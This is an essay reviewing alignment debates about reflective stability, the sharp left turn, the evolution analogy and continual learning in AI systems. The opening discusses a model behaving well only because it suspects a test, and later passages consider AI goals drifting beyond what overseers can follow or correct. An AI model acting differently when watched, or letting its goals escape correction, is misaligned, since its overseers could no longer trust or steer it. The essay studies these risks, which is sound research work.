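P(A | b) / P(B | b) = [P(b | A) / P(b | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

When both hypotheses predict the behavior equally well, the fraction in the first brackets is 1, so the observer's odds stay the same. Making more observations of this kind doesn't change them either.

Testers therefore try to create situations in which models with different aims would behave differently, such as an apparently unguarded chance to break a rule. But a model that passes up the chance may do so because it is well behaved or because it suspects a test.

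This supports only the claim that a model's observed behavior may not reveal its aims. A model could suspect it is being tested just because tests look artificial, and it might behave the same way when it isn't being tested.

If a mind must go through a long stretch of discovery without correction, people need to know beforehand what its ultimate ends are and that they are stable. In *Fundamental question: What determines a mind's effects?*, finished on 9 April 2023, tsvibt tries to work out what they would need to know. He defines a mind's effects as the differences between the world with it and the world without it. He asks about the direction of its *ultimate* effects because a mind may later reverse anything it did only as a means.

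Benson-Tilsen wants to find an element that determines a mind's effects and is small enough for people to handle. People must be able to know that it is in control, it must be able to express the kinds of things they care about, and its influence must survive whatever else the mind learns. He admits that there may be no such element. Saying that all of the mind's neurons and inputs together determine its effects is true but useless, like handing over a whole computer to someone who asks where it does addition. Running the mind and adjusting it until the results are right would work if people could check every case, but they can't do that even for a program that sorts lists.

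The obvious candidate is a utility function, a score over possible outcomes that an idealized agent tries to maximize. TsviBT (2023), in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, calls this a "rudder" and writes that asking for one had led the April essay away from the question. The April essay does mention looser possibilities, such as a virtue the mind holds to or deliberation like a parliament's.

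Benson-Tilsen also corrected the April essay's claim that nothing specifies the effects of an entirely autonomous mind. He added that the mind can specify them itself and may have to, because it starts out incoherent and must choose how to care about things as its concepts change. This fits poorly with his rough definition of an agent as a mind with a fixed criterion. On the corrected view, a growing mind might acquire a fixed criterion only late, and an observer at the start would have to predict a choice the mind had not yet made.

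### What lasts in a mind that changes itself

In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* (June 2024), TsviBT summarized the problem in a short argument. A highly capable mind has a source of knowledge, and that source involves deep change. A lot of deep change means that many strong goal pursuits are acting on everything in the mind. Under that pressure, no architecture, constraint or way of thinking lasts unless something makes it last. So anyone who wants an AI to remain one that doesn't kill all humans has to know what sort of thing can last. Whatever steers the mind must actively keep itself in place, which he calls the reflective stability of goals. He allows for exceptions and possible ways around the problem.

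This brings him closer to Soares than the March essay does, because here the good property itself tends to disappear. In the March essay, an observer lost track of a mind that might still be behaving well.

One reader found the argument too unclear to analyze, particularly the steps from knowledge to deep change and from deep change to strong forces. The complaint is reasonable, because a mind could learn many facts about beetles without creating any pressure for its goals to change. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as "deep".

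Benson-Tilsen tried to explain this to another participant with the example of a program that reasons by Bayes' rule. The probabilities of its hypotheses change as data come in, while the rule for updating them stays the same. He doesn't think this makes the rule a stable core, because the program could come to do its real thinking with ideas that differ from the items labeled "hypotheses" in its memory. The updating rule its designers wrote would then no longer describe how it thinks.

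The participant doubted that a very capable mind would find it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen partly agreed. He said he had no idea what happens in the limit, but guessed that whatever determines a mind's ultimate effects would become stable in some important senses. He mainly expects the parts that people now regard as the core architecture to be overturned. If that is right, a growing mind eventually stabilizes, but the danger is that its designers' safeguards will be gone by then.

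Another commenter agreed that most researchers working on current AI systems ignore the problem. The commenter thought those researchers often assume, without saying so, that people will stay in charge of how an AI updates its goals and beliefs. The commenter thought this could work but wanted researchers to be explicit about it. The approach reduces the many properties that need to last to one, the AI's willingness to let people correct it, which still has to survive everything the AI learns.

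None of this was obvious in the language models of the time. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, noted that this had led researchers to disagree about whether they must solve reflective stability before they can safely delegate intellectual work to AI. They proposed that the problem could appear later if a model stepped back from its task to reconsider its priorities and its preferences were unstable enough to shift when it did. This is narrower than Benson-Tilsen's claim about strong minds in general, but researchers can look for both the stepping back and the unstable preferences in existing models.

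### One predictable mind

Much of this reasoning is about minds in general, but designers might need only one mind that they can predict. In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) criticized some alignment researchers for using the title sentence as a slogan, and gave about a 65% chance that it incorrectly describes what people know. Wyeth is a computer science PhD student at the University of Waterloo who works on the mathematical theory of universal artificial intelligence. When Benson-Tilsen raised his "fundamental question" in the discussion, Wyeth replied that it probably has no clean general answer, just like the question of what determines the course of an ecosystem.

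Wyeth mainly objected to Benson-Tilsen's claim in the April essay that designing a mind with specifiable effects is "out of order" until people understand how minds in general come to have their effects. Wyeth replied that it is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write verifiable programs even though they can't verify arbitrary ones.

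Sorting a list illustrates this. Benson-Tilsen uses it as an example of something nobody can check case by case. Twenty different items have 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 77 years. But a programmer can write the program to take the items one at a time and insert each in its proper place among those already sorted. If the first k items are in order and the program inserts the next one correctly, the first k + 1 are in order. A single item is always in order, so the program works for every list. The programmer can prove this in a few lines without knowing anything about other people's sorting programs.

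Benson-Tilsen conceded that people may not need to understand all minds, or even most of them, and that the claim was wrong as Wyeth had read it. He stood by the passage in its context, saying it worked through a tension between needing only one mind that works and having to understand minds somewhat more generally to design it. He said he didn't know how much more generally. He also rejected the comparison with ecosystems, because a mind can to a large degree aim itself, while a disturbed ecosystem doesn't pull itself back on course.

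Benson-Tilsen's argument could still hold despite the sorting proof, which requires the programmer to know what each instruction does and that the program will not replace its insertion step halfway through the list. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a mind that learns new ways of thinking as it runs. Wyeth himself observed that even agents with a sound theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run. He considers this a communication problem and would prefer that researchers study narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

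Benson-Tilsen thinks that those narrower concepts are central to what a mind is. He estimated, using numbers he admits are made up, that half of alignment falls within the core theory of agency. Wyeth argued that someone who wants to understand trust should aim at trust, and that aiming at the nature of mind is a strategic mistake.

Benson-Tilsen believes that some things can last in a mind that otherwise changes radically. He thinks he could decide now never to torture anyone pointlessly and, if left to direct his own growth, would never reverse that decision. He calls this a "perhaps not very accountable sense", and he has no explanation of what would make such a decision hold in a machine.

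## Whether the argument survives the objections to the evolution analogy

Benson-Tilsen finished *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* on 11 March 2023, a month before Quintin Pope published the best-known criticism of the comparison between AI and human evolution. Pope was criticizing Soares's argument, but his objections could also weaken Benson-Tilsen's if it relies on the same comparison.

### Why Pope considers human history a special case

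Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the rapid growth of human capabilities to culture. What an animal learns during its life disappears when it dies. Its offspring inherit only its genes, which natural selection changes very slowly. Humans teach their children, so each generation starts with part of what the previous one learned.

He estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 1.2 × 10⁹ / 10⁴ = 120,000 times as fast as evolution. This only required people to stop losing everything they learned, without any sudden improvement in their brains.

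Pope sees no comparable waste in AI development. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large model, which keeps what it learns. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old training would add little. If, hypothetically, each model used ten times as much as the last, perfect reuse would add only a tenth to the new model's training.

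To repeat the human case, he says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. deliberately create a learning process inside the main training process, with an objective that doesn't mention human values;
2. give this inner process about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer one;
3. let it run without supervision, limits or intervention.

Pope compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. It would also be a poor way to make a capable AI. One experimental method used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's work.

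Pope also rejects the idea that humans' indifference to genetic fitness is a warning about AI. Every human brain learns from its own surroundings, so he sees a modern human as a new training run on different data. The usual comparison instead holds that evolution trained humans in one environment and they then behaved differently in another, like a model that goes wrong once people start using it.

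None of this rules out rapid progress. Pope thinks AIs could speed up AI research or gather useful training data for themselves, but he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to test in advance.

### How much evidence the human case provides

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that Pope's conditions are stricter than necessary. He says an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately, and that it wouldn't need a billionfold advantage. He also argues that if civilization had developed steadily over millions of years and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would seem less likely, so the actual history should make it seem more likely.

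In a comment below Mowshowitz's post, Pope answered that his conditions applied only to a turn with the same causes as the human one. He also explained why he gives the human case no weight. Let H be the human leap in capability and G the hypothesis that general features of learning systems cause such leaps. The strength of the evidence for G is

P(H | G) / P(H | not G).

Soares's argument requires the denominator of the ratio to be close to 0. Pope thinks it is close to 1, because culture would have produced the leap anyway. If he is right, the ratio is about 1, and the human case is not evidence for or against G.

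The calculation is sound, but it depends on Pope's account of culture. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) cites Jan Kulveit's objection that nobody knows which human innovation made the difference. It might have been symbolic language, accurate imitation or new social structures. Kulveit also argues that many animals already had ways to pass on some of what they learned, including imitation, so it would be surprising if so large an advantage had gone unused until humans.

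Suppose a reader gives Pope's account a 50% chance of being right, and thinks P(H | not G) is 1 if it is right and only 0.1 if it is wrong. The average is then 0.55. If P(H | G) is 1, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which would raise a 50% belief in G to about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reader who is only half convinced by Pope could treat the human case as modest evidence. Pope's title claims more than that reader would accept, but Soares's central analogy would still lose most of its force.

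### What the essay needs from evolution

Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't depend on even this modest evidence. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* mentions evolution once, to illustrate that people can know how to make something grow without knowing how it thinks, and AlphaZero would have illustrated this just as well.

The argument rests on the four obstacles to understanding a mind that keeps learning, not on the evolution analogy. All four could exist even if humans had evolved to care only about genetic fitness.

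Pope says people shouldn't use evolution even as an "illustrative example" when forecasting AI progress. But he means an example of a mechanism that might produce a sharp left turn, whereas Benson-Tilsen uses evolution to make a simpler point about knowledge.

The objections are a bigger problem for one of the companion essays, in which Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind could go on learning after its training stopped, as human science would continue if genetic evolution stopped. This comparison assumes that the AI contains a learner separate from its training process, much as a brain is separate from evolution. Pope objects that developers don't normally build AI that way. The comparison shows that such a separation can exist, but not that AI training will produce one. Benson-Tilsen's other reasons for expecting continued learning, such as the overlap between using an idea and extending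 it, don't depend on the comparison.

### Growth that is gradual and supervised

Pope expects AI to improve less abruptly than humans did, and this matters more to the essay than his criticism of the analogy. Benson-Tilsen's argument requires an AI's mind to change faster than observers can learn about it, which could happen without a sudden leap.

If a developer updates a model every month and researchers need six weeks to understand each update, then after a year they will have studied only eight of the twelve updates. They will keep falling further behind even though every update is small. If they needed only three weeks, they would keep up. Gradual growth could therefore remove the problem, but only if it is slow enough for researchers to keep pace. Benson-Tilsen says that a mind must change very rapidly to go far beyond human understanding, which is partly an assumption about how long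 people are willing to wait.

Pope also lists eight alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability. He doesn't expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques, although engineers might have to make adjustments. He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability, because different architectures may need different tools.

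That exception covers much of what concerns Benson-Tilsen. A developer could keep using human feedback successfully while losing track of how the resulting models work. Pope's evidence therefore counts more against Soares's prediction that alignment will fail than against Benson-Tilsen's claim that understanding will fail. The evidence also comes from advances that people designed, such as more efficient training. Pope is more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, since strange feedback loops could lead them away from human values.

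Another difference is that people can supervise an AI system's training, while evolution never corrected a brain that was learning the wrong thing. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes this difference in terms of "optimization slack", meaning how far an inner learner can get before the outer process corrects it. Human feedback on every output leaves little slack, while a system that chooses its own training data has a lot. A commenter replied that measuring slack wouldn't settle the dispute. Pope's side might concede if there were a lot of slack, but if there were only a little, Soares's side would still ask whether people could and would use their chances to correct the system.

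Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to doubt that they could. A teacher who marks every line of a proof they can't follow gives plenty of feedback but little guidance. Slack describes how soon a correction arrives, but not whether the person making it knows what is wrong.

Supervisors aren't usually in that position yet. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing it directly. They sometimes need another model's help because there is so much to read, not because it is too hard to understand. The mathematical proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 are an exception, since people could check many of them in Lean before anyone understood them.

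### Whether alignment generalizes further than capability

Some critics argue the opposite of what Soares claims. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's ability to judge them should carry over to new situations more reliably than its ability to act.

He gives several reasons. In training from human feedback, the reward model that scores outputs is often a small addition to a much larger network. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Language models can learn human values from the enormous amount people write about those values. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, but there is no such simple rule for acting competently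 under uncertainty.

If Millidge is right, a mind could keep a good understanding of human values as it moved into areas where no human could follow its thinking. Soares's conclusion would then not follow from Benson-Tilsen's, because losing track of the mind wouldn't imply that it was likely to do harm. Observers would still have trouble telling whether a particular mind was of this kind.

But an AI can understand what people value without caring about it. Millidge says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in systems that rely partly on learned habits rather than explicit planning. He also accepts that a reward model can have flaws, which a more powerful system might exploit if it were trained to maximize the score without restraint.

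*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the interpretability company Goodfire, explains why flaws in values might last longer than flaws in ability. Suppose training leaves an AI with the false rule that problems involving logarithms almost always have answers beginning with 2. When the AI models a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will be wrong, and it can trace the error and stop using the rule. Now suppose training meant to make the AI nice also leaves it wanting people to depend on it. No failed calculation will reveal this desire as a mistake, and the AI will judge it by its current values, which include the desire itself. It would help if the AI wanted to have the values its trainers intended, but the trainers would first have to instill that wish.

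This supports Soares's asymmetry with a mechanism that doesn't depend on human history, though the post also uses evolution to illustrate it. The mechanism explains why a flaw would persist, but not why it would get worse. A slightly wrong value might do little damage in a mind with few options.

### Byrnes's autonomous learning loop

Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review from January 2025, is about what happens as a mind's options multiply. It comes closer to Benson-Tilsen's argument than any other work in this debate.

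Byrnes says that open-ended progress needs three ingredients: generating ideas, selecting among them and accumulating the results. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can do all three and come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero could also improve without new data from people, because the rules of chess determined which games it had won. The proof checker Lean can do the selecting in formal mathematics. No such checker exists for moral philosophy or running a business, where people rely heavily on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together.

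Pope argued that an AI can teach itself only where it recognizes good outputs better than it produces them. Byrnes agrees in part, but adds that the ability to recognize good outputs can also improve with practice. If AIs can improve theirs this way, the lack of an external checker may not limit them for long.

Byrnes shares Pope's view that natural selection is too unlike AI training to be very informative about it. He replaces the evolution analogy with a story about Ev, a fictional designer who builds human brains 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high genetic fitness. She gives them drives that work well in her tests, then leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. Ev represents the programmers and learning within a lifetime represents AI training.

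Pope had already rejected this kind of repair in his answer to Mowshowitz, arguing that programmers and evolution "choose" designs for very different reasons. But Byrnes's main worry doesn't depend on Ev. An AI that runs the loop will keep finding new options and new ways of thinking about them. It will keep correcting its beliefs through experiments and logic, but it can't use them to check whether it still wants what its makers intended.

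A commenter on Byrnes's review expected progress to be gradual, because the computing power needed for training seems to grow as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Doubling the accuracy would then take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. Byrnes replied that he was describing a different route to greater capability, like the one humans took from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains.

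Benson-Tilsen's "trajectory of creativity" closely resembles this loop. Byrnes's version is easier to test because he identifies the ingredients, so researchers can check which of them a given system has. Benson-Tilsen says more about how learning changes the parts a mind already had, and why someone inspecting that mind might not notice. Byrnes worries about a designer who is surprised by what the AI wants, while Benson-Tilsen worries about an observer who can't tell what the AI is thinking or what it will do. These worries overlap when new concepts change what an AI is pursuing, which both writers expect to happen.

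Byrnes is closer to Soares than to Benson-Tilsen on timing. He expects a transition when AIs acquire the full loop, though he thinks it will probably happen more gradually than in a single training run.

Like Benson-Tilsen, Byrnes thinks people could keep up if they took part in each discovery, but he expects developers to build AIs that no longer need them. He also considers giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, much as people entrust the future to the next generation. This wouldn't help anyone predict the AI, but it might make the uncertainty easier to accept. He remains mostly pessimistic but isn't sure.

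Byrnes's review isn't a response to Benson-Tilsen. He names the posts he discusses, by Soares, Pope, Millidge and others, and doesn't cite "The fraught voyage of aligned novelty". A stored copy of the essay's Alignment Forum page shows no comments, and the recorded discussion took place under its companion pieces. The resemblance supports the essay's argument only to a limited extent, because the two writers share influences. Benson-Tilsen worked at MIRI and borrows Yudkowsky's terms, and Byrnes starts from Yudkowsky's and Soares's arguments.

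### Whether released models now have the loop

In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models didn't have the full loop to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and often recognize bad ones, but they had no good way to make the corrections permanent. He also wrote that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model had done so for ten major open problems by August 2026. A much larger set of results from OpenAI followed in October.

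A model can solve hard problems without the whole loop, since it can work on each one separately. In March 2026 Byrnes still thought that language models lacked real continual learning. In the discussion of his *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it couldn't build on them. It would have to understand matrices before eigenvectors, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would stay fixed as it read, so it would have to make sense of the unfamiliar material again each time it produced the next piece of text.

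A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself to use later, and that further training could make it better at this. Byrnes answered that such notes would be just one more textbook. Nobody had run the experiment. Byrnes also cited a consensus among mathematicians that models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. That consensus predates the October results, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz said uses a completely new construction.

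Byrnes's January 2025 judgement therefore no longer describes what released systems can do. Coding agents generate solutions, select among them by running tests and accumulate the results in their files. In mathematics, Lean can select valid proofs, which later work can build on. His narrower claim about lasting changes to the network has held up better. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observed in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that the field still largely treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model has in front of it.

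Researchers at Anthropic expected this to change soon. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought it would take more than a few years. Whether Douglas was right depends largely on whether well-kept notes count as learning, which Byrnes and his commenters were debating.
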